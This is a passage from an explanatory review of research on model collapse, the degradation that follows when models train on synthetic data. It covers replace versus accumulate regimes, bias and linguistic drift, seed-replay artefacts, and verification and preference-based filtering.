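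To measure bias, the team had the model choose between two occupations for each person and compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies within each occupation. The gap in the table is the root mean square of those differences, in percentage points. All the models began with one round on human biographies, so the last three rows compare them after the same number of rounds.

| Training | MMLU accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
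|---|---|---|---|
| One round on human biographies | 42.1% | 80.1% | 13.2 |
| Five rounds, human only | 34.6% | 74.3% | 12.6 |
| Five rounds, the last four seeded | 33.8% | 81.9% | 20.4 |
| Five rounds, the last four few-shot | 26.9% | 76.5% | 13.9 |

In the seeded runs, nearly all of the fall in MMLU accuracy also occurred in the control. Repeated training on a small, narrow corpus caused that part of the fall, and the synthetic text added less than one point. In the few-shot runs, accuracy fell almost eight points more with synthetic text than with human text. Repeated fine-tuning could also explain part of the decline that Keisha and colleagues found, although it alone would not explain why the decline came sooner when a larger share of the data was synthetic.

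The seeded synthetic data made a clear difference to the gender gap. After one round, the model recognised nurses from their biographies 43 percentage points more often when the nurses were women than when they were men, up from 9 points at the start. When the team instead restarted every round from the same earlier weights, MMLU accuracy fell by only three points in the seeded runs, but the gap still rose from 13.2 to 17.9 points. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, since it separates the effect of the data from the degradation caused by repeated training.

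Bias fluctuated more in Proskurina and colleagues' figures than their description of consistent growth suggests. The few-shot gap rose to 18.8, then fell to about where it began as the model became worse at the task overall. For biographies of fashion models, the seeded gap swung from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's between two consecutive rounds.

### The order in which language degrades

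Tail loss explains why rare things disappear, but it is little help in predicting which features of language are most exposed. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) takes its predictions from research on iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns an artificial language from the previous person's attempts at it. Irregularities tend to disappear as the language is passed on.

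One experiment ran two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, through ten generations, with five runs per condition. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and a fresh copy of the original pretrained model was trained on them. After ten generations without filtering, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic constructions such as simple transitive sentences. Use of irregular English verb forms fell by 43%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

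Guo, Wu and Yiu also measured systematicity, meaning how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It improved at first, from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. One possible explanation for the rise is that early generations cleaned up messy web text. To test this, the team repeated the experiment starting from artificial text with no irregularities. Systematicity still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, so the clean-up may account for much of the original rise.

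In the control condition, keeping a random 70% of the passages made no difference, and systematicity ended at 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most coherent and informative held it at 0.48, so the benefit came from which passages were kept, not from having less text. The grammar filter in the story experiment, by contrast, sped up the loss of variety.

(One of the paper's results is hard to interpret. The exponent of the word-frequency curve fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which the paper takes as a sign of narrowing. A lower exponent ordinarily means a flatter curve, with relatively more use of rarer words.)

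### Code models that review their own work

Programs are easier to check than prose because a compiler will reject some of the bad ones. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, used this to compare ways of screening a model's programs before it trains on them. They mainly tested SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and repeated the test with models from three other families. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those.

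If $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and $r(x,c)$ is the probability that the reviewer accepts it, the next model trains on

$$q(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)$$

If a reviewer accepts every model output with the same probability, $r$ is constant and $q$ equals $p$, so the loop runs as if there were no review.

Every policy left the models below their starting point on programming benchmarks. Fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiled and met certain quality rules, kept the code valid and sometimes slowed the decline, but they could not stop it because a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. When the model reviewed its own programs, the results could look good at first, but the filter then lost its effect. In the clearest case, where the model gave yes-or-no verdicts, it became worse at judging code as well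 as writing it, so its acceptance scores rose while the correctness of its code fell.

### Replayed random numbers

Theories of model collapse assume that each generation's text is a fresh random sample from the model. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a common way of running the experiments violates this assumption, with large effects.

A computer produces its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their work. vLLM, the software that Liu and Han used to generate text, chooses each token by drawing a random number for every entry in the vocabulary and picking the entry whose probability is largest relative to its number. If a batch of requests shares one seed, every request gets the same numbers at the same step, so a token that draws a small number at the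 tenth step is favored at that position in every text in the batch.

Fine-tuning on a batch of generated text raises the probability of the words that random sampling happened to favor in it. If the next generation uses the same random seed, sampling favors the same words again, and they are already more probable than before. Liu and Han compare this to soldiers marching in step across a bridge, with each footfall adding to the swing.

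They tested eight models with one to four billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings from Wikipedia articles, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. For StableLM-2-1.6B, they tried all four combinations of sharing and reusing the random numbers. The table shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were unique at the start and after three generations.

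| | Same numbers every generation | New numbers every generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared across the batch** | 98% → 15% | 98% → 96% |
| **Separate for each request** | 99.9% → 99.8% | 99.9% → 99.9% |

Only the combination of sharing and reuse caused the rapid loss, with a single phrase ending up in every text. The model's weights had also changed to favor that phrase, which still appeared in 46% of the texts when Liu and Han gave each request its own seed again. However, the rapid loss did not occur at a temperature of 0.7.

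Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted, and the perplexity of their text, as measured by another model, rose over three generations. The increase ranged from a third to roughly a doubling. The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B, one of the three, produced word salad by the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation by the third. Its diversity score stayed near the maximum throughout because its nonsensical outputs differed from one another.

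It is unclear how many earlier results this problem affects. Liu and Han examined one other published experiment, in which Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B. In the data released for one iteration, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not say how much of that experiment's outcome was due to the copying. The Nature result should be unaffected, since ordinary beam search draws no random numbers. Keisha and colleagues fixed their seeds, but by Liu and Han's account that would matter only if their software also shared the random draws across a batch.

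### How the designs compare

| Study | Models | Generations | Human documents in later training sets | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125m | 9 | None, or 10% of the original data | None |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model (images) | Up to 10 | None, a fixed set, or fresh images | None |
| Guo, Shang and colleagues | OPT-350M | 6 | None, or 20% | None, or a grammar filter |
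| Keisha and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | About 14 | None, 50% or 75% | None |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | None, with a human-only control | None |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B | 10 | None | None, random, or by quality |
| Song and colleagues | SantaCoder 1.1B and three other families | Repeated rounds | None | None, outside checks, or self-review |
| Liu and Han | Eight models of 1B to 4B | 3 to 8 | None | Half the texts kept |

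All eight studies tested full replacement, in which later generations train only on synthetic examples, and four never mixed human documents with synthetic ones. In most of the text experiments, though, people had written the prompts. Seven studies included unfiltered runs, and four of those filtered nothing in any run. Six of the seven language studies ran their main experiments on models with four billion parameters or fewer, and the seventh used models with seven billion.

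The experiments also differ in how they depart from the raw samples that theory assumes, so their speeds of decline are not comparable. Beam search, a top-$p$ cut of 0.1 and a shared seed each distort the output before the next model trains on it. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) varied how each training set combines original, fresh and generated data. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu's summary, its output stayed correct while diversity declined, the reverse of what Keisha and colleagues stress.

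The speeds measured in these experiments are a poor guide to how fast a frontier lab's models would degrade. The biography corpus had 2 million tokens, while Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion, 15 million times as many. At that scale, losses from finite sampling should be far slower than in these experiments, but systematic distortions don't shrink as the sample grows. If a generator links nurses with women a little too strongly, or avoids unusual sentence structures, a model trained on its text will learn the same pattern, however large the sample.

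None of the language studies pre-trained a model from scratch, either. Shumailov and colleagues say this was because of the cost. Starting from pretrained weights probably hides some of the damage, as it did in Le's test with OPT-125m. But it can also add damage unrelated to synthetic data, as the human-only control in the biography experiment showed. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger for a given model without such a control, and most of these studies had none.

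The findings about measurement seem more likely to hold at other scales. Perplexity on the training text improved while bias grew, and diversity scores stayed high while a model wrote nonsense. A lab that tracked only one of these metrics could miss a problem at any scale.

The synthetic text was also unlike most of what a large developer would use. These models mostly trained on continuations written by themselves or by another small model, rather than on text from a stronger model or rewrites of human documents. The nearest comparison for a lab worried about stray AI text on the web is Keisha and colleagues' run with 25% synthetic data, where accuracy held up until late in the series. That share is still much larger than a few per cent, and the text came from a single one-billion-parameter model rather than from many systems whose output people had chosen to publish.

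## Why keeping the human data changes the outcome

Most of the runs described so far followed the replace regime, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Developers don't have to work that way, because the text people wrote before chatbots existed is still available, and a lab can train its next model on that text along with any synthetic text that has appeared since. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the replace regime with an accumulate regime, in which each generation trains on the original human data plus all the synthetic data made so far. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, human data make up only a tenth of the tenth training set, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The damage still levels off in the simplest case, and a short calculation can show why.

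### Errors that add up and errors that average out

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ by multiplying each of $d$ features by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x \cdot w^* + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ human examples. It then produces synthetic data by relabelling the same inputs with its predictions plus new noise of the same variance.

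Let $X$ be the table of inputs, $E_i$ the noise in the labels of round $i$, and $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ the matrix that turns a set of labels into fitted weights. The first fit gives $\hat w_1 = w^* + AE_1$. Under replacement, the model in round $n$ sees only the labels $X\hat w_{n-1} + E_n$. Since $AX$ is the identity matrix,

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + AE_n$$

Each fit adds a new error of the same typical size and removes none of the old ones. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add, and after $n$ fits the expected squared error is $n$ times what it was after the first.

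Under accumulation, the model fits $n$ sets of labels for the same inputs, which amounts to averaging $n$ separate fits. The first $n-1$ sets average out to the previous model, $\hat w_{n-1}$. The newest set alone would give $\hat w_{n-1} + AE_n$. Therefore

$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + AE_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{AE_n}{n}$$

The noise from round 10 now enters at a tenth of its size and adds only a hundredth as much squared error. For independent features with unit variance that follow a bell curve, the two test errors are

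$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The fraction in front is the first model's error, not counting the noise that no model could predict. Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, accumulation never raises the error by more than 64%, however many rounds follow. (One line of the published proof miscounts how often each noise term appears, but the final formula is right.)

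With 100 features, 1,100 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is $100/999$, or about 0.1. In the table's third regime, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the training set grows as fast as it does under accumulation.

| Number of fits | Replace | All synthetic, growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
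| 10 | 1.00 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.519 | 0.164 |

A growing training set slows the damage considerably, but unless the old data is kept, the error still rises without limit, roughly as the logarithm of $n$.

A developer who discarded the synthetic data and refitted the original 1,100 examples, though, would still have an error of 0.100. Ten rounds of accumulation make the error 55% higher than that. With 11,000 human examples instead, the error would have fallen to about 0.009. The synthetic labels contain no information about $w^*$ that the human labels lack, so in this setting they can only add noise.

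### Language models, molecules and images

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran the comparison on neural networks. They pre-trained a language model from scratch in every round, which the language experiments in the previous section did not do. Their models were small, with 9 to 126 million parameters. The original data came from TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. The table gives the test loss on those stories after one pass over each training set.

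| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The smallest model's loss reached 2.91 after ten rounds of replacement. When the team instead let the all-synthetic training set grow, the model's loss at round 4 was 2.18, between the losses for the other two regimes, as in the regression. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 made replacement much worse, with a loss of 9.85 by round 10, while accumulation at the same temperature still gave a loss of 1.75 at round 4.

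The loss fell below its starting point when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data, which the regression formula doesn't predict. Longer training probably explains this. On a fifth of TinyStories, one pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three synthetic datasets by round 4 lowered it to 2.28. But three passes over the original stories alone gave 1.99 in fewer training steps. The lower losses under accumulation therefore don't show that the models learned anything useful from synthetic text.

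(GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "human" data in this experiment are themselves synthetic. That doesn't matter for testing whether a loop drifts away from its starting point, but the stories lack most of the rare material whose loss is the main worry.)

The team also trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional molecular shapes, on 40,000 examples for eight rounds. The test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation but rose under replacement, mostly in the first synthetic round.

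The image results are less reassuring. The team trained variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities' faces. When synthetic images replaced the earlier data, the generated faces all ended up looking alike. When synthetic images were added to the earlier data, the results were much better, but the error still rose slowly. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but gradually lost details such as glasses and accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it had mostly stopped generating them unprompted. This matches the early loss of rare features that Shumailov and colleagues described, and it happened even though all the original photographs were still in the training set.

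### How far the bound extends

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, applied accumulation to the bell curve, whose variance falls to zero under replacement. When the model refits all the data so far, round $t$ removes on average only a fraction $1/(nt^2)$ of the variance, where $n$ is the number of samples per round. Multiplying what remains over infinitely many rounds gives

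$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] \to \sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

With $n = 100$, about 98.4% of the variance remains no matter how many generations are trained. This figure is for the maximum-likelihood fit, and the $n-1$ correction makes the loss even smaller. The squared error of the mean also levels off. For large $n$, it settles at $\pi^2/6$ times the error of the first fit, the same constant as in the regression.

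In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) explain why the constant recurs. With enough data, the error of most standard estimators is close to an average of contributions from individual data points, so it behaves like the error of a linear regression. They prove the bound for exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson, and for common methods such as logistic regression.

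Their proof fixes the number of generations and then lets the sample size go to infinity. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) point out in *When Models Don't Collapse* that this leaves open what happens as the human share of the data shrinks to nothing. The paper shows that models meeting certain smoothness conditions stay close to the truth even then, provided that the number of samples per generation grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations, which is a very mild requirement.

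Without such conditions, accumulation does not guarantee that later models stay good. Barzilai and Shamir construct families of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second, trained on half human and half synthetic data, has a substantial chance of being bad. These examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. However, one condition looks doubtful because it requires every small change to the parameters to measurably affect the model's output, and many parameter changes in large networks have no effect.

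A more practical gap is that the $\pi^2/6$ bound covers only random errors, which partly cancel. Suppose that each round of generation also shifts the weights by the same amount $b$ in the same direction, as a low sampling temperature or a persistent stereotype might. Under replacement, the total shift after $n$ fits is $(n-1)b$. Under accumulation, the recursion above gives

$$b\left(\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\right)$$

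The sum is $1.9b$ after 10 fits and $4.2b$ after 100, compared with $9b$ and $99b$ under replacement. Accumulation greatly slows systematic drift, but the sum has no upper limit. This agrees with the theorem of Marchi, Soatto and colleagues on sampling at temperatures other than 1.

### When the training budget is fixed

Accumulation also requires each model to train on all the data produced so far, so the tenth model processes ten times as much data as the first. Training sets have been growing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three generations. But the supply of synthetic text could grow faster than a lab's computing power, and the lab would then have to train on a sample of the available data.

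Kazdan and colleagues tested this case by keeping all the data but training each model on a random subset of fixed size. After ten equal rounds, only about a tenth of that subset comes from the original data. The five settings were fitting bell curves, a smoothing method called kernel density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuning, and pre-training on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. Each model has the sampling error of a small training set, but its output makes up only a small part of the pool from which later models draw.

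In the same paper, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters got worse when fine-tuned under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. These models are larger than almost all those in earlier collapse experiments. But Liu and Han found mass duplication in one round of the 27-billion-parameter model's data, so sampling faults may have contributed to the result.

The team also tested more directly whether to include synthetic data at all. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and replies, then used it to generate about 55,000 usable replies. They mixed varying numbers of these with 128 to 12,000 of the original examples and trained a fresh copy of the base model on each mixture. With 1,024 original examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss on held-out original data. With more than 1,024, adding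 synthetic examples almost always raised the loss. In some cases, removing all the synthetic examples lowered the loss more than doubling the number of original ones did.

That result supports a human-only corpus for a lab with plenty of human text, but only over adding raw model output, because the model's replies were not checked or corrected.

### A single human data point

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a result that sounds far more optimistic. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that even one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described the finding as a way for language models to avoid collapse "even if all the other data is AI-generated".

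The theorem is real but says much less about language models. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, the preprint of the work, study exponential families. In each round, a model generates $M$ data points, $m$ more arrive from outside, and the next model fits the combined set. With $m = 0$ and maximum-likelihood fitting, the model always ends up stuck producing only a narrow set of outputs. With $m \geq 1$ it can avoid getting stuck, and in the long run its parameters $\theta$ follow the distribution

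$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \theta)}$$

Here $q$ is the true distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ fits it. The number of synthetic points, $M$, does not appear, so even a vast amount of synthetic data can't cancel the outside data's effect.

This protection can be weak even for a model with one parameter, such as the probability that a coin lands heads. Suppose the coin is fair. Without real flips, the model eventually predicts all heads or all tails. With one real flip per round, the formula implies that the model's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model no longer gets stuck at either end, but its estimate contains no information about the coin. With $m$ real flips per round, the model is about as accurate as one trained only on $2m+1$ real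 flips. With 100 real flips per round, its estimate would typically be off by 3.5 percentage points.

Rare items are preserved less well. If a word makes up one in every thousand words and a counting model receives one real word per round, the same formula puts the model's probability for that word below a tenth of its true value about 98% of the time. The model has technically not collapsed, because the word can always come back, but the word is effectively missing most of the time.

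One document would therefore not protect a language model. The theorem requires new outside data in every round, not one document added once. It shows that the model won't get stuck permanently, but keeping the model close to the truth takes many outside points per round. Both the drift and the pull back towards the truth also take a number of rounds comparable to $M$, so with billions of documents per round, the long-run formula applies only after more rounds than any developer will run. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks have far more parameters than the classical theory assumes. They also write that the benefit of outside data depends on the model and on where the data come from, a qualification that "in all cases" omits. Roudi told Live Science that testing larger models is the next step.

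### How much human data is enough

If one point is too few, a lab would want to know what ratio of human to synthetic data is safe. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive such a ratio for a model that chooses among $n$ possible outcomes. The training set keeps growing, with $\mu$ new human items for every synthetic one. They describe the learned distribution $\theta$ with the equation

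$$\dot\theta = \big(\tau(\theta) - \theta\big) + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta) + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the distortion from sampling at some temperature, the second is the pull towards the human distribution $\theta_0$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from imperfect training.

An earlier analysis of this equation measured error by ordinary Euclidean distance, which hides large differences when there are many outcomes. Suppose that one model spreads its probability evenly over half of 10,000 outcomes and another over the other half. They have nothing in common, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. The Fisher–Rao distance,

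$$d_{\text{FR}}(\theta, \vartheta) = \arccos \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\theta_i \vartheta_i}$$

equals $\pi/2$ for these two models, the largest value it can take, however many outcomes there are.

With this measure, the guarantee requires far more human data. At a temperature of 1 with accurate training, it requires a ratio of human to synthetic data of at least about $2/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is 1%, the theorem requires more than 20,000 human items per synthetic one. To keep the error at around $1/n$, the ratio has to grow slightly faster than $n^{5/2}$, whereas the Euclidean analysis suggested $n$. For a vocabulary of $n = 50{,}000$ tokens, $n^{5/2}$ is over 500 billion, ignoring constant factors. At that ratio, a corpus of 30 trillion human tokens could include only about fifty synthetic ones.

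Those figures are a poor basis for a lab's planning because the theorem gives a sufficient ratio, not the minimum the abstract refers to, and a much lower one may also work. At a temperature of 1, the equation's distortion term is zero, so any steady supply of human data pulls the model back towards the human distribution. The remaining error in each outcome's probability is at most about the training error divided by $\mu$, so equal amounts of human and synthetic data would leave an error no larger than the training error. That could still be ruinous for a rare outcome, whose whole probability may be smaller than the error. The rarest material therefore determines how much human data a guarantee requires.

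### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about whether accumulation prevents collapse is over the word. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse in use:

- **Loss on human data:** it jumps catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit.
- **Shape of the distribution:** its variance shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of data vanish or blur together, its tail disappears, or the model starts producing things that the real data never contained.
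- **Scaling:** additional data improves the model less than it used to.

The same result can count as collapse under some of these definitions but not others. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept a fixed set of real faces in the training loop, their image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that keeping the real data prevents collapse, because they counted only a rise in error without limit, while Alemohammad's group counted any rise.

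Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data after every round. In practice, labs increase their computing power, improve the quality of their data, and keep adding both human and synthetic text. Under those conditions, they say, several prominent collapse scenarios are easy to avoid. But they regard the loss of tails as a real threat and think it deserves more of the attention that the catastrophic scenarios now get.

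Schaeffer, Kazdan and their collaborators are right that deleting the human data matters, and a lab that keeps its human corpus has little reason to fear the runaway decline seen under replacement. But their papers define collapse as error that grows without limit, which is the definition most favourable to accumulation. It can also miss a complete collapse. In the maximum-likelihood version of the bell-curve loop under replacement, every run narrows to a single point. Yet the expected squared Wasserstein distance from the original curve, the measure of error that Shumailov and colleagues used, never exceeds twice the original variance. Because that error is bounded, this doesn't count as collapse under their definition, even though the model has lost all its variety.

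A developer choosing a corpus has to decide whether to train the next model with or without the synthetic text, a question the bound doesn't answer. For that decision, the definition that matters most is "rises at all". By that standard, synthetic data did harm in the regression and in most of the Gemma mixtures with plenty of original examples. Barzilai and Shamir also cite theoretical work in which even a small share of synthetic data does significant harm in a single round of training. A lab can therefore agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that catastrophic collapse is unlikely and still have good reason to exclude unchecked model output from its training data.

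## What checking and selecting synthetic data does

In most proofs and experiments on model collapse, all of a model's output goes into the next training set, but developers usually discard some of it first. Transformer reported that AI companies in 2024 were already running automated tests on synthetic data, especially in maths and coding, or having people filter it. The next model learns from a filtered distribution, as the code models in Song and colleagues' experiments did. If the filter depends on something outside the model, such as the result of running a program, the accepted examples contain information that the model lacked.

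Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so about 93% of the selected answers (57 of 61) are right. The verifier doesn't have to be able to answer the questions itself, and checking is often much easier than answering.

When the same verifier checks hard questions, a larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong. If the model gets only 5% of these questions right, only a third of the accepted answers are correct. Hard questions also supply fewer correct examples, about 5 per 100 attempts compared with 57 for the easier questions, so the filtered training set leans towards questions the model could already answer.

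### When selected data can match human data

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be in a simple case. A generator labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and gets a fraction $p$ of the labels wrong. A verifier accepts right labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. A linear classifier then trains on the accepted examples, of which there is an unlimited supply. It becomes as accurate as any classifier could be if

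$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

This condition holds exactly when right labels outnumber wrong ones after selection, because $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$ rearranges to the line above. Past the threshold, the classifier learns the reverse of the truth. With the verifier from the example, $p_\star$ is about 0.90, so the generator could be wrong nearly nine times out of ten and still be below the threshold.

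The formula also gives $p_\star = 1/2$ when there is no verifier, which implies that unchecked data from any generator that is right more than half the time would be safe. That is too optimistic because of the kind of error the theory assumes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as independent noise on two-way labels, which averages out in a large enough sample. A real model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and more data won't average that out. Even in Feng and colleagues' simulations, which used finite data, results with one weak verifier were best at about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more.

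### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues then trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task whose correct answers can be computed. A prediction counted as correct if its total error was within 1%, and the model got 20.2% right. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time. But the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time, so the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which candidates were correct.

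Training a new model on 10 million unchecked predictions, 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from, produced a model worse than the generator. With an exact verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Verifiers that accepted every right answer and some wrong ones could also help. The new model began to outperform the generator at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, which means accepting about 54% of the wrong answers.

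Another test used a million generated examples and a looser tolerance of 2%. The table shows accuracy after training on them.

| Training data | The generator itself (66% before) | A new model | A stronger model (93% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked answer per matrix | 61.6% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| Only answers that pass the check | 61.8% | 72.1% | 82.1% |
| Best of 50 candidates | 74.1% | 84.0% | 87.3% |

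Discarding wrong answers barely helped the generator, probably because it could already solve the remaining examples. Searching 50 candidates did help, because it turned up answers the generator would not normally have given. The stronger model got worse in every row of the results, so even checked data from a weaker generator can do damage. This is perhaps the paper's most important result for a lab that already has a good model.

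In its language experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had the model summarise all the articles. The team scored the results with Rouge-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with the human one. Training on the highest-scoring eighth of the generated summaries beat training on all the human summaries. The selection method weakens this as evidence for synthetic data, because it required a human summary of every article and used the same score as the final test.

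Feng and colleagues also tested selection without the human summaries. They used a fine-tuned Llama 3 model as the judge, and although it wrote better summaries than the generator, its selections were no better than random ones. Selecting the summaries that the generator itself found most probable did produce a better model. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the generator choosing from eight times as many articles as it had trained on, which added new human text to the data even though no one checked the summaries. They suggest measuring $\phi$ and $\psi$ before training, because a judge's skill at the task is a poor guide to how well it selects.

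### What a verifier can miss

Repeated checking can remove errors that a verifier misses at random, but not errors it always misses. If the verifier in the opening example made its mistakes at random, filtering another batch from a model that was 93% right would raise the figure to about 99%. But if the wrong answers it accepted were all of a kind it always misses, the new model would reproduce them, the verifier would accept them again, and the data would stay about 93% right however many rounds followed.

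Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. Their verifier uses an approximate estimate of the true weights, centred on $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. Filtering reduces random error but introduces the verifier's bias. At first the reduction in error can outweigh the bias, so the model improves. In the long run the model's weights converge to $\theta_c$, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. A model that starts closer to the true weights than $\theta_c$ is will therefore eventually get worse.

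The short-run gain appeared in an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered images, the generator produced clearer digits than at the start, and they looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly.

The severity of the bias depends on the verifier. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the statement it is given, and Feng and colleagues mention compilers, unit tests and precomputed solutions as other natural verifiers for code and maths. These come close to $\psi = 0$, but only for the property they test. A proof can be valid for a badly translated statement, a faulty program can pass incomplete tests, and a solution can reach the known answer by faulty reasoning. Essays, advice and most other writing have no such test, so developers rely on people's preferences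 or on another model as judge.

### Selection by preference

Image services often show a user four pictures and let the user pick one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens if each new model trains on the pictures that people picked. In their model, each picture has a reward $r(x)$, and the user picks from the options with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. When there are many options to choose from, each round multiplies a picture's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. After $t$ rounds,

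$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Small preferences therefore compound. If two styles start out equally common and one has a reward 0.1 higher, users choose that one in 52.5% of head-to-head comparisons. It is 2.7 times as common as the other after 10 rounds and 148 times as common after 50. The other style nearly disappears without anyone intending it, even though users choose it in almost half of comparisons.

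Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends with only the highest-reward outputs, which keep their original proportions relative to each other. A pass-or-fail check gives every right answer the same reward, so in this idealised loop they all survive, including the unusual ones. A preference score has many levels, and the loop removes everything below the top one.

The reward can also narrow the output in unintended ways. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues had an image generator produce 50,000 small pictures per round and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier could identify confidently. Object type was not part of the rule, but the classifier was more confident about some types than others, and the mix of aeroplanes, animals and vehicles became steadily more uneven. When real pictures made up two-thirds of each training set, the mix stayed roughly balanced and the average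 reward still rose somewhat.

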